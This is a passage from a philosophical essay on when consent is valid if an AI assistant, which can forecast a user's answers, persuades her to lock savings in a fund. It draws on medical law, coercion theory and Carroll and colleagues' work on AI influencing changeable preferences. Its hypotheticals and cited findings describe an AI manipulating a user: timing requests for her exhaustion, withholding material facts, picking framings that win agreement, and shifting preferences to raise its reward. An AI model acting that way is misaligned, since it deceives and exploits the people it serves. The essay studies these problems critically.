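A warning about framing has the same weakness if the assistant writes it. Chwang requires doctors to deal only with the most important framing effects, since nobody can remove them all, so somebody has to decide which those are. He also suggests that an honest attempt might be enough when a patient stays biased after a thorough explanation. A surgeon who explains as well as she can meets that standard, but an assistant doesn't if it forecasts which explanation would leave Mira's answer unchanged and sends her that one. An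 auditor couldn't tell the two cases apart from the transcript, because the words would be the same.

### Which facts are material

The rule against omissions depends on the word "material", and courts have disagreed about who decides what it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three standards. The professional standard is the easiest to apply without asking what matters to the patient, because other doctors can testify about what is customarily disclosed.

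In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a nineteen-year-old had agreed to a back operation without being told that it carried about a 1% risk of paralysis, and he suffered paralysis afterwards. A US federal appeals court refused to let the medical profession define what patients are entitled to know. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to consider it significant.

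The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and diabetic, and in such pregnancies there was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The court accepted the reasonable-person test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or reasonably should know, that this particular patient would be likely to consider it significant.

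Both doctors withheld a risk because they thought that disclosing it could change the patient's decision. The surgeon thought that mentioning paralysis might deter patients from operations they needed, and the obstetrician thought that most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. Their reason for withholding these risks is good evidence that they were material.

This suggests a neutral test, on which a fact is material if hearing it would change this person's decision. Director relies on a similar test in arguing that doctors need not disclose facts about framing, since information that wouldn't affect the patient's choice is no more relevant to her consent than the number of the operating room. An assistant that can forecast Mira's answers could apply the test better than a doctor, by checking which omitted facts would change her yes to a no.

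The test would make the assistant disclose too much. Mira might refuse if she learned that the fund's manager has the same surname as her former husband, or that its office is on the thirteenth floor. The assistant presumably need not tell her either fact. To exclude them, it has to distinguish facts that are reasons for her from facts that merely put her off, and a forecast of her answer can't do this because it is a refusal in both cases. A reasonable-person standard excludes them, but only because "reasonable" already includes a judgement about which facts should matter.

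Sellers' custom would let the assistant leave out Mira's boiler, and the custom might get worse if every seller used an assistant that had learned to omit such things. A reasonable person in Mira's position would want to be reminded that she may soon face a large bill, so the boiler is probably material on the *Canterbury* test, if her "position" includes the state of her house. On the second part of the *Montgomery* test, the boiler is clearly material if the assistant knows that she worries about the heating.

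Defenders of neutral rules have a good reply here. The assistant needs only modest knowledge of one person's concerns, not a theory of human values. To disclose the boiler, it has to know that Mira cares about being able to pay for repairs. It doesn't need to know whether she is right to care, how repairs compare with a comfortable retirement, or what other people value. Similarly, a surgeon who learns that a patient sings for a living can warn her about a small risk to her voice without deciding how valuable music is. If the assistant doesn't know what Mira cares about, it can ask, "Is there anything you might need this money for in the next five years?"

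I think this reply largely answers the charge that nobody can apply a rule about material facts without such a theory. But it reduces privacy, because an assistant that must disclose whatever matters to a particular person has to find out what that is, whereas the household robot stayed out of its owner's private life. The assistant can be less intrusive by first asking what the person is willing to discuss.

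Even an assistant that discloses everything can choose how to frame it. It could write, "You would still have £6,000 in your savings account if the boiler needed replacing," or it could write, "The boiler may not last the winter, and £20,000 of your £26,000 would be out of reach for five years." Both messages are true, and both mention the lock's most important consequence for Mira. If she would say yes to the first and no to the second, the list permits the assistant to send the first because it would get a yes.

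## The view that validity depends on what the asker has a right to do

On a moralized account, whether Mira's yes was valid depends partly on how the assistant was entitled to treat her. An inspector who didn't know this could not tell whether her yes was valid, even with the transcript, the fund's documents and a perfect measure of the assistant's influence. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, distinguishes accounts by whether their conditions for valid consent refer essentially to the asker wronging the consenter. Nelson and colleagues want conditions that make no such reference. Defenders of moralized accounts think this is impossible, because consent can remain valid under heavy pressure yet be invalidated by light pressure.

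### Threats, offers and baselines

Someone who makes a threat proposes to leave a person worse off if she refuses, and someone who makes an offer proposes to leave her better off if she accepts. In both cases she does better by agreeing, so telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline to compare the proposal with. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed using the normal and expected course of events as the baseline. "Expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires, and Nozick saw that these can differ. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the owner's proposal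 a threat.

Later writers have mostly kept the moral baseline. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) describe a public-sector pharmacist who refuses to hand over a medicine without a bribe. A patient who won't pay is no worse off than before, yet the pharmacist seems to coerce him. DeGrazia and Millum conclude that a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the person worse off than she *should* be. This test also distinguishes a robber from a surgeon. Both may truthfully tell someone that he will die unless he agrees, but the surgeon isn't responsible for the danger and proposes to remove it.

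Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, compare two cases with identical options. In the first, a man who runs a charity's government-funded kitchen tells an eligible guest that she gets no dinner unless she brings a bottle of wine. In the second, he says the same to an acquaintance he has invited to his home. The first demand is coercive because the guest at the kitchen has a right to the meal, while the second is an ordinary condition on a favour.

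Suppose Mira's assistant has handled her bill payments for free for two years, and now tells her that it will charge £10 a month unless she joins the fund. This is a threat if the company promised to keep the service free, but an offer of a discount if the company had the right to charge her all along, even though she stands to lose the same £10 a month in both cases. The company has forbidden the assistant to threaten her, but the assistant can't follow that instruction without knowing what the company owes her.

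### Why pressure alone does not settle it

A defender of neutral rules could avoid the word "threat" and limit pressure from any source. O'Neil examines several versions of this limit for people who join medical research for money, assuming the money doesn't impair their judgement. If a payment is excessive whenever it persuades someone to take part, few people with risky jobs took them voluntarily. If it is excessive when it leaves no reasonable alternative, a rich person who accepts a huge sum has acted involuntarily. If it is excessive only when the alternatives are unacceptable, the same reasoning seems to disqualify the consent of a cancer patient who accepts chemotherapy because she would otherwise die.

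Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, compares two ways of buying a sofa. One buyer offers a million pounds to an owner who badly needs to pay her mortgage. Another threatens to beat her unless she sells. She may find the threat easier to resist than the money, especially if she is unusually brave. Even so, her consent is valid if she takes the million and invalid if she gives in to the threat. Kiener concludes that validity depends on whether the buyer has deprived her of a fair opportunity to decide, and that difficulty of resisting is only a rough sign of this.

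Wertheimer (1983), in *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, makes pressure one of two conditions for involuntary agreement. He was writing about plea bargains, in which a defendant pleads guilty in exchange for a lighter sentence. Someone agrees involuntarily if and only if the other party in some way compels her to agree and it is wrong to compel her. A gunman's victim meets both conditions. Suppose instead that a patient sues for $1,000,000 and settles for $200,000 because the defendant threatens a long trial. The defendant has done nothing wrong by proposing to defend himself in court, so her agreement is voluntary even if she feels that she has no choice.

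The test requires compulsion as well as wrongdoing, so consent given under a wrongful threat may still be valid. Wertheimer cites *Kaplan v. Kaplan*, in which a husband signed property over to his wife after she threatened to publicise his affairs. Even assuming that the threat was wrongful, the court declined to find that the prospect of embarrassment had controlled his will. Millum imagines an unarmed robber who says, "Your money or I mock you!" It would be strange for the victim to claim that the robber had forced him to pay.

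These cases count against the simple view that every wrongful threat invalidates consent, but they don't restore the neutral account. Kiener's sofa owner gives in to a threat that most people would find frightening, even if she could have held out. Wertheimer rejects a purely psychological measure of compulsion, so he may be able to agree with Kiener about this case.

The moralized view also handles the hospital's £5,000 offer, which the inspector who measured only control could not. The hospital is free to give Mira money and to tell her about it, so on this view its influence is legitimate however strong it is. But the view is not always more protective. Wertheimer later applied it to medical research and concluded that most worries about whether participants consent voluntarily are not well founded. On this view, a homeless man who enrols because he needs the payment gives valid consent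 if the researchers haven't wronged him.

### Four conditions and a learned influence

The test that Appelbaum and colleagues propose requires an influence to be external, intentional, illegitimate and causally linked to the choice. The moral condition is "illegitimate", which means that the person has no right, by generally accepted moral norms, to exert the influence. A wife may tell her husband that she will leave him unless he enters a study that treats his drinking, since spouses are generally free to end a marriage. A doctor who threatens to stop treating his patient has no such right, because he has taken on a duty of fidelity to her, though the wife's ultimatum could easily be harder to bear. Family members can also exert illegitimate influence, for example by withholding a patient's disability cheque until she enrols.

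The assistant's messages to Mira are an external influence. Her exhaustion after a third night shift is internal, and on this test an internal state such as confusion or fear may make a decision incompetent or unwise but never involuntary. Appelbaum and colleagues cite a US Supreme Court ruling that upheld a murder confession although the defendant said hallucinated voices had told him to confess. If the message reached Mira at eight in the morning by coincidence, her tiredness would bear only on her competence. If the assistant chose eight o'clock because she would be tired, her tiredness could also bear on whether her consent was voluntary. Appelbaum and colleagues allow that hard circumstances can create the conditions for someone else's deliberate influence, and the same presumably applies to tiredness.

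Intention is a harder condition for the assistant to meet. For a decision to be involuntary, Appelbaum and colleagues require that a person acted deliberately, intending to influence it. Suppose the assistant learned in training that nurses say yes more often after night shifts, and nobody at the company knows. On a literal reading of the test, Mira's decision is voluntary unless the assistant has intentions of its own. The company would then have a reason not to find out what its product had learned.

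One reply is that the company did intend to influence her, because it built a system to sell the fund and rewarded it for completed transfers, even if it never chose the method. That seems right where a company trains on sales. It is less convincing where the company rewards only users' approval. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, that reward was enough to teach the model to hide the drawbacks of a choice.

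A better reply starts from the purpose of the condition, which is to keep poverty or a shortage of other treatments from making people's choices involuntary. Otherwise, poor people would lose the right to decide for themselves. A learned tactic differs from poverty in that training kept the tactic because of its effect on people's answers. The condition could cover any influence that a person chose, or a training process selected, for its effect on the answer. It would then cover the eight o'clock message and still exclude poverty. This would be a substantive amendment, because Appelbaum and colleagues based their test on the law of informed consent, which is concerned with how people behave.

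Some philosophers might want to weaken the condition further. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, considers a person who agrees to surgery because of a view she absorbed from novels, films, school lessons and her parents. Her preference is genuine and its content isn't troubling, yet we may feel that her consent isn't completely effective. If that feeling is right, an influence can weaken consent even if no one aimed it at the decision. It would then be hard to say which preferences leave consent fully effective, since most people got theirs in much the same way.

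The causal condition also needs a baseline. An assistant with perfect forecasts gets a yes from 59.7% of the invented population described earlier. The number of those yeses it caused depends on what it would otherwise have done.

| If the assistant had instead... | Yeses it would have lost |
|---|---|
| never asked | 100% |
| sent each person the presentation she liked least | 83% |
| picked a presentation at random | 50% |
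| sent each person her second-favourite presentation | 3% |

For most people in the movable half, the assistant could have got the same yes in some other way. If that is enough to break the causal link, nearly every yes passes, but none does if the comparison is with never asking. On the moralized account, the natural comparison is with the request the assistant *ought* to have made. Each person's case then has a definite answer, but only once someone has said how the assistant ought to have asked. The causal condition therefore depends on a moral judgement, as the term "illegitimate" already did.

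Investigators would also struggle to collect the evidence. Appelbaum and colleagues used their four conditions to design interviews with 88 people who had recently joined clinical trials. Thirty-one people (35%) reported offers, three reported pressure and none reported threats. Of the 85 who rated how voluntary their decision had been, 73 called it completely voluntary. The researchers found this reassuring but noted that they could not have detected influences that participants had not noticed. Mira would probably tell such an interviewer that nobody had pressed her, and she could not report that the assistant had tested its timing on other nurses.

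### Betty and Alan

Even with a complete record of what the assistant did, someone would still have to decide which influences were illegitimate. Nudges work through biases and mental shortcuts instead of argument. Writers on nudges usually ask whether a person could easily resist the influence, whether it was transparent, and whether it left her reasoning rational. Kiener devised two cases to show that these three tests don't settle whether consent is valid.

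The first, *Racial Bias*, begins with a real patient, Betty, who has early cervical cancer that surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses because she feels well and doesn't trust a black doctor. In the part Kiener invents, Betty believes that white men from her religious community are almost infallible, so the doctor sends in a white male nurse from that community. The nurse tells her only to take the medical evidence seriously and make her own decision. Betty realises how stubborn she has been, considers the evidence and agrees to the operation.

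The nurse's influence fails all three tests. Betty doesn't know that the medical team arranged it, she could hardly have resisted it, and it exploits an irrational bias. Kiener still thinks Betty's consent is valid, because the nurse got her to look at the facts and she agreed on the basis of those facts. He would judge the case differently if Betty had thought the nurse was telling her to consent and had simply obeyed.

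In *TV Bully*, Alan says publicly that people have a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never volunteered because he hates medical procedures. Carl, a clinical investigator with a grudge against him, arranges to appear on the same live programme and asks Alan in front of the audience to join his trial. Alan sees exactly what Carl is doing. He is a practised interviewee who could dodge the question, and he reflects before he answers, but he is tired and agrees to join.

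Carl's influence passes all three tests, and Kiener thinks it invalidates Alan's consent. Carl laid a trap, cut short Alan's deliberation for his own ends, and broke an investigator's duty not to sabotage the decisions of potential volunteers. For support, Kiener cites the contemporary philosopher David Owens, who holds that an influence invalidates consent when it wrongs the consenter. He also cites Samuel Pufendorf, an early modern theorist of contract, who held that an asker disqualifies himself by breaking a norm of the role in which he receives the consent.

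The verdict on Betty is easier to accept than the one on Alan. Someone could reasonably hold that Carl behaved badly but that Alan, who understood everything and could have declined, still gave his permission. Kiener concedes that such consent might count as voluntary in some settings outside medicine. He uses the two cases to motivate a different test and doesn't treat either as decisive.

### Justifying the influence to the consenter

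On Kiener's account, a nudge undermines a patient's voluntary consent if and only if the doctor could not justify it *to that patient*. The patient could ask, "Why is it permissible for *you* [...] to obtain consent from *me* [...] in this way?" The two need not actually have this conversation, but there must be a good answer that respects the patient's own claims on the doctor. Helping to save other people is not enough to justify the nudge.

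Kiener derives three principles for medicine. The doctor must honour the patient's trust, both by acting only in ways he could reveal without causing justified resentment and by not abusing his greater power. He must respect her entitlement to form and pursue her own idea of a good life. He must also help her decide without illegitimately controlling her decision.

In another example, a woman refuses a vaccine because she believes a conspiracy theory. Her physician asks whether anti-vaccine propaganda could be a Russian or Chinese plot to weaken Americans' health, and she agrees to the injection. If the question made her see that her style of reasoning could support anything, the physician has helped her to think. If she simply adopted the new theory and the physician encouraged it, Kiener regards her consent as invalid, even though the vaccine is good for her. He therefore rejects a proposal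 by Gorin and colleagues that doctors may nudge patients towards their objective best interests when conversation can't correct a bias.

The test separates two things Mira's assistant might do. Suppose it knows that she skims anything about money but reads every message about her ward, so it opens with a line about shift pay to get her to read about the five-year lock. She might be annoyed if she found out, but the assistant could give her a good reason for doing it. If it chose to write at eight in the morning because she would be too tired to think, it could not give her a good reason. Kiener gives exploiting a person's tiredness as an example of illegitimate control.

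An assistant that forecasts Mira's answers might also forecast which justifications she would accept, but this would not help it, because Kiener's principles do not depend entirely on what the consenter thinks. A physician who strengthened a patient's irrational fear of vaccines would violate these principles even if the patient was grateful. However, an auditor could not learn from the transcript why the assistant had picked a particular hour or opening line.

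### Disclosure as a limit on control

The philosophers Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum argue that valid consent has separate requirements for understanding and disclosure. In their view, the consenter has to understand only that someone is asking her permission, what she would be permitting, and how to give or refuse it. The asker must also disclose any further information that she has a claim to receive, because withholding it would illegitimately control her decision. They argue that treating disclosure mainly as a means to understanding confuses these two requirements. If disclosure did matter mainly for that reason, many people's consent to clinical trials would appear to be invalid, because they misunderstand important parts of what researchers have told them.

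On this view, it matters why someone is ignorant. If a researcher clearly explains a risk and the volunteer doesn't take it in, her consent may still be valid. If the researcher conceals the same risk, her consent isn't valid, even though she knows just as much in both cases.

The idea helps with the case of Mira's boiler. She already knows about the boiler, so it is hard to claim that the assistant left her uninformed. A complaint about control is more plausible, if the assistant predicts that she won't think of the boiler and says nothing in order to get a yes. Whether this wrongs her depends on whether she has a claim to a reminder. A friend who looked after her bills would surely owe her one, but a stranger selling the fund at her door probably would not, even if he had noticed the boiler engineer's van outside.

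### Whose duties an AI should have

The assistant keeps Mira's accounts as a bookkeeper would, answers her questions about money as an adviser would, and earns its maker a fee as a salesperson would. Kiener says that his three principles belong to medicine and that other relationships, such as the one between parties to a contract, may need different ones. A household AI has no long-established professional norms comparable to those of medicine. If salespeople may choose their moment and advisers may not, Mira's consent in response to the same message at the same hour is valid when the assistant acts as a salesperson and invalid when it acts as an adviser.

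Experts who share a theory of consent can disagree about what participants have a right to demand, even in medical research, which has well-established roles and decades of codes and committees behind it. The US Office for Human Research Protections ruled that researchers running a trial that might benefit patients cannot require them to let others use their leftover blood or tissue in unrelated studies. The office called this requirement coercive. Steel and Wendler accept the office's account of coercion, which is close to Wertheimer's, but disagree with the ruling. In their view, patients have no right to join a trial free of conditions that serve the ethical aims of research, and those aims include helping future studies.

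A regulator could give the assistant a doctor's duties, which would protect Mira well. But doctors must promote their patients' well-being, and to do the same for Mira, the assistant would have to judge whether the fund was good for her. Designers adopted a consent rule partly to avoid that judgement. An adviser's duty to recommend only suitable products raises a similar difficulty, though over a narrower range of questions.

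The regulator might do better to borrow only the duties whose reasons apply to the assistant. Patients need to trust doctors because they can't monitor everything a doctor does and know far less than the doctor. Mira is in at least as weak a position with an assistant that has her bank records and can forecast her replies, and the company invited her to rely on it. Those facts support Kiener's ban on abusing a superior position, whatever the company calls its product. The law of undue influence also gives special protection to people in relationships of trust. The ban would rule out timing the request for when she is exhausted, and probably also not telling her about the boiler.

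This fills only part of the gap, because it doesn't settle whether the assistant may put the fund's good record in the first sentence and the lock in the third, as most human salespeople would. A ban on choosing any presentation *because* it is likely to get a yes would settle that, but it would hold the assistant to a stricter standard than a shopkeeper. Perhaps the assistant's ability to predict her answers justifies the stricter standard, but that moral claim needs an argument.

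### Whether the account is circular

On the moralized account, consent is valid only if the asker did not violate the consenter's rights in getting it. But people's rights often depend on what they have consented to, so the explanation may be circular.

The simplest form of this objection fails. Wertheimer insists that a proposal can't be wrongful merely because it compels someone to agree. A gunman's proposal is wrongful because he has no right to shoot people. It doesn't matter that his victim could waive some of her rights by consenting, because her right not to be shot exists before he asks her for anything.

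The objection is stronger when the asker's rights come from an earlier agreement. Suppose that when Mira installed the assistant she accepted terms that let it "personalise the content and timing of messages". The company could argue that she gave it the right to write to her at eight in the morning. That is true only if her acceptance of the terms was valid, which depends on how the company was entitled to ask for it. If the company points to an even earlier agreement, the same question comes up again. The regress ends only at claims that Mira has without any agreement. Nearly everyone accepts that she has such claims against violence and fraud, but a claim against well-chosen timing is more controversial.

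Kiener's appeal to respect for autonomy risks a different circularity. If respecting autonomy just means using only legitimate influence, we can't use it to work out which influence is legitimate. He avoids this by naming particular wrongs, including shaming or distracting the consenter, exploiting her anxiety and encouraging a false belief. An inspector could recognise many of these without a theory of consent, but it still takes a moral judgement to include them in the list and leave out the million-pound offer.

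The company can't avoid that judgement just by pointing out that it may write to customers at any hour and put true sentences in any order. It doesn't follow that it may choose the hour and the order that work best on Mira, because a right to do each of two things does not guarantee a right to combine them in a proposal. In blackmail, for example, a man may be free to reveal a neighbour's affair and free to ask the neighbour for money, but he wrongs the neighbour by offering silence in exchange for money.

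Wertheimer accordingly thinks his test needs "a theory of the morality of proposals", and he claims to have supplied only its structure. He notes that someone who wants the state to stay out of people's bargains could define wrongful proposals very narrowly, while someone who favours more intervention could define them broadly. Under his test, a narrow definition that covers only force and fraud would let the company act on Mira's yes and move her £20,000, but a broad one that includes exploiting her tiredness would require it to ask her again when she has slept.

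## The view that the person's own endorsement decides

Wertheimer left open which proposals are wrongful. If a regulator or a philosopher decides, Mira has to live with someone else's opinion of what is fair to her, so perhaps she should decide herself. On the endorsement view, an influence is legitimate if the person accepts it, or would accept it once she knew how it worked. One customer may want an assistant that nags her at well-chosen moments, while another wants only the figures. The assistant could treat each as she prefers, and nobody would need to write one list of fair influences for everyone.

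Mira might agree to a method of influence before the assistant uses it. She might learn afterwards what it did and be content. Or she might never think about it, but be someone who *would* be content if she reflected under good conditions. These forms of endorsement can conflict, since people regret some influences they agreed to and are grateful for others they would have refused. Kiener's justification test differs from all three, because an influence that the patient welcomes can still fail it.

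### Preferences about how preferences form

Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences are or will be, such as a man's wish to be rid of a racist instinct. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences form. Mira may want to become less timid about money, and to do so by reading about investment. An assistant that made her bolder by writing to her when she was exhausted would satisfy her meta-preference but violate her preference about the process.

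In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher John Christman proposes a test based on how preferences form. He argues that a person is not autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she acquired it would make her disavow it. He imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because captors kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would reject her devotion on discovering this, her autonomy is in doubt. A trait can be a person's own without her wholehearted approval, as long as she wouldn't feel alienated from it. By alienation, Christman means wanting to repudiate the trait, change it and resist its effects.

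The test is her attitude to the trait in light of its history, not her attitude to the history itself. A man may think his parents were too strict and still accept how he turned out. Christman's earlier version (1991) put more weight on the process. As quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), it holds that a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

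The two versions can disagree about Mira. Suppose she discovers that the assistant wrote at eight in the morning because tired nurses say yes. She is furious, but after a good sleep she still wants the fund. Her desire probably fails the 1991 test, because she would have resisted the way it developed, but it passes the later one. The later test seems right about whether the desire is hers now. But the company moved her money because of what she said at eight o'clock. Her view that afternoon may be a good reason to leave the money in the fund, without showing that she had given permission that morning. (Christman was writing about when citizens' values count as their own in politics, so this is a problem only for extending his test to consent.)

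A review of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that hypothetical reflection is too weak a test of autonomy, because a person who had never examined her life could count as fully autonomous as long as she would not have minded what she found.

### Agreeing in advance to be nudged

Actual consent to a method of influence avoids that objection. The fullest recent case for it concerns end-of-life care, where a patient may have to choose between palliative care, assisted dying and life-prolonging treatment with severe side effects. In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) proposes letting some of these patients first choose how to make the decision. They could choose "narrow" shared decision-making, in which the clinician supplies information and asks what they prefer, or the "broad" kind, in which the clinician may also recommend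 a treatment and challenge their reasoning or values.

The clinician must present this first choice as neutrally as possible and recommend neither style. Abernethy also requires the clinician to explain the drawbacks of the broad style, including patients' tendency to defer to doctors, and to disclose any conflict of interest. The patient can switch styles at any time. Abernethy limits the defence to trusting relationships in which the patient is competent and emotionally ready to choose. Abernethy claims only that the offer would not wrong the patient.

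Critics would say that the broad style exposes dying patients to undue influence from recommendations and from nudges that bypass their reasoning. Undue influence invalidates consent, so a doctor who then helped the patient die would be killing someone who had not validly agreed. Abernethy answers partly that the permitted nudges help patients reason. For example, if one vivid story dominates a patient's thinking, the clinician may make other examples equally vivid. Abernethy also argues, more ambitiously, that a patient's informed and voluntary choice of the broad style makes influences legitimate that would otherwise be undue. Hypnosis also bypasses reason, but it is not undue if the person validly consents to it. Similarly, a patient who consents to surgery does not have to consent to each incision.

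The hypnosis analogy supports only part of the argument. Someone who agrees to hypnosis permits the hypnotist to hypnotise her, but that doesn't settle whether she can validly sell her car while she is under, even if she had agreed that he might raise the subject. Abernethy needs both the influence and the resulting decision to be valid, because the critics were worried about the death that follows. On a moralized account, the decision may be valid if the influence is, since an influence that doesn't wrong the patient leaves her consent intact. But if valid consent also requires freedom from controlling influence, as Nelson and colleagues hold, a patient who agreed to be controlled still doesn't meet that requirement.

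Abernethy also considers whether the first choice could itself go wrong, since a patient might choose the broad style out of deference to the doctor. Abernethy replies that neutrality and disclosure make this unlikely, and that consent driven by deference can still be valid, as when a patient accepts an operation largely because a doctor recommended it. A difference in power does not invalidate consent either, unless the patient feels pressure or plausibly fears retaliation. Abernethy concedes that things "might be different" if a clinician deliberately triggered a bias to steer the patient towards the broad style, and forbids clinicians to do this.

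The argument depends heavily on that concession. If deference never spoiled consent, patients would hardly need to agree to the broad style in advance, because their deference during the treatment decision would be harmless too. The argument therefore has to distinguish a bias that happens to be at work from one that somebody exploits, and drawing that distinction means judging the asker's conduct.

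The company could copy the proposal by having Mira choose, when she installs the assistant, between plain information and active persuasion. It would have to tell her about its fee. But no presentation of that choice is neutral if Chwang is right, and the assistant may know which presentation will get her to choose persuasion. If people responded to this choice as the invented population responded to the fund, an assistant with perfect forecasts would get permission to persuade from about twice as many people as one that picked a presentation at random. Most of those permissions would depend on how the choice was presented.

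### The regress

To rule out such an influence on her advance consent, Mira would have to consent to the way the assistant asked for it, and the assistant could shape that answer too. Philosophers have raised the same objection to theories that make autonomy depend on endorsing one's own desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that manipulation or oppression may taint a person's reflective judgements as badly as the desires she is judging. She would then need to endorse her endorsement, and so on without end.

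Endorsement afterwards is even more exposed to the assistant's influence, because that influence has already had its effect. If the assistant spends a month persuading Mira that it understands money better than she does, she may learn how it got her consent and approve. She might also come to approve without further persuasion. Christman reviews evidence that people readily accept ideas that fit their picture of themselves and resist those that disturb it. A nurse who thinks of herself as sensible with money, and has just locked up £20,000, has a motive to find the decision sensible.

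Most replies to the regress put conditions on the reflection. Christman excludes reflection influenced by factors that guarantee a particular result, such as intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, or an education that gave someone little chance to raise questions. This stops the regress in the cases he has in mind, because we can recognise torture without asking its victim to endorse our view of it.

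The assistant's influence is harder to classify. It might have ten truthful ways to explain to Mira what it did, and choose the one she will find acceptable. On the earlier assumptions, nearly everyone in the movable half would then approve, and all of them could still concentrate and ask questions. Christman's clause could exclude this too, but only if someone decides that choosing an explanation for its effect distorts reflection and that choosing one for its clarity helps it. Some philosophers add the stronger condition that a person must be free of external constraint when she forms her desires and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this threatens the account's neutrality, because people who freely choose a life of obedience would no longer count as autonomous.

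### When earlier and later selves disagree

Even if a method made all reflection clear and honest, a person's earlier and later selves might still sincerely disagree about an influence. Engineers often model an AI's decisions with a fixed reward function, which scores every step according to what the person wants. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a "cognitive state", θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change her θ.

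In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in the "influenced" state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. In his natural state, Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state, he wants it always to show them, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best by the preferences he has in both states, so they call the case "normatively ambiguous".

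Suppose the AI scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time. The first conspiracy scores −100, because natural Bob hates it, and each later one scores 100 with influenced Bob. If doing nothing scores zero, the AI breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third, so it will convert him if its horizon is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for models with two sets of preferences and a one-way switch between them. If the person's average satisfaction after the switch can exceed the highest average possible without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction at each moment will cause the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. Making the AI short-sighted doesn't reliably help, since clickbait gets clicks immediately and damages the user's trust only later.

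Most readers will side with natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. For example, the AI might offer Bob therapy, which he dreads now but would later be very glad to have had. Since the mathematics is the same in both stories, whatever justifies siding with the earlier Bob in one and the later Bob in the other must come from outside the model.

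They compared eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI may gain by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Almost any influence passes if she ends up approving |
| The person at the start | Her early views may become locked in, or her later self may be miserable |
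| The selves she would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person now, with no regard for later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One self that the designers treat as correct | Designers have to decide which self is correct |
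| Every self she could become, each of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

All eight either risked undesirable influence or were too cautious to be of much use. Endorsement afterwards corresponds to the second row, which Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche" for influence. They suggest that ordinary training on human ratings resembles it, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

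These toy examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the AI knows exactly what each self wants, which real systems would have to find out. More importantly for the endorsement view, people in the model cannot directly evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another, so their preferences about such changes appear only indirectly. Adding those preferences would probably not settle Bob's case, because natural Bob would object to the conversion and influenced Bob might be grateful for it.

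### Who should judge

One reply is to fix the standard before the AI has any influence. When Mira installs the assistant, she could list the methods it may use, and the company could hold the assistant to that list. This seems sensible for a single request about £20,000, but it could go badly wrong over a lifetime. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The original preferences may also be bad. A therapy chatbot that held a patient to his first preferences might encourage the unhealthy habits of thought he came in with.

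Mira therefore has to be able to revise her list, and the assistant may then influence the revision. She could be allowed to add restrictions at any time but not to remove them, so that the assistant would gain nothing by influencing her. But if she had learned a lot about investing and now wanted blunter advice, she couldn't have it. To distinguish that change of mind from one the assistant had engineered, somebody would need a view about which ways of changing a person are legitimate.

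Another reply is that an outsider, such as an independent adviser, could ask Mira what she endorses. The assistant would then not control the wording or timing of the question. This works well for advance consent, when the assistant has had little opportunity to change her. An outsider who asks afterwards would be talking to someone the assistant has already influenced. An interviewer who questioned the converted Bob would hear how much he likes conspiracies, and could discount his answer only by concluding that the conversion had damaged his judgement.

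The outsider would also have to explain how the influence worked. It could be true both that nurses tend to read messages at eight and that tired people agree more readily, and Mira might forgive the first reason but not the second. If the outsider instead estimates what Mira *would* say, a second objection, from the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, applies. Other people could then decide for her whether her values were her own, which undermines her authority to speak for herself.

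The most openly moral reply is to idealize the judge. Many theories say that someone's true preferences are those she would have if she were fully informed, reflected rationally, and had no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues answer that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life. Christman describes a character for whom that may be true, the married Jude of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*. Jude breaks into cold sweats at the thought of losing his cousin Sue, but on reflection he concludes that he feels only a friend's concern for her. More time to think might just have made him better at explaining his love away. Mira could choose her own conditions for good reflection, but the assistant could influence that choice too.

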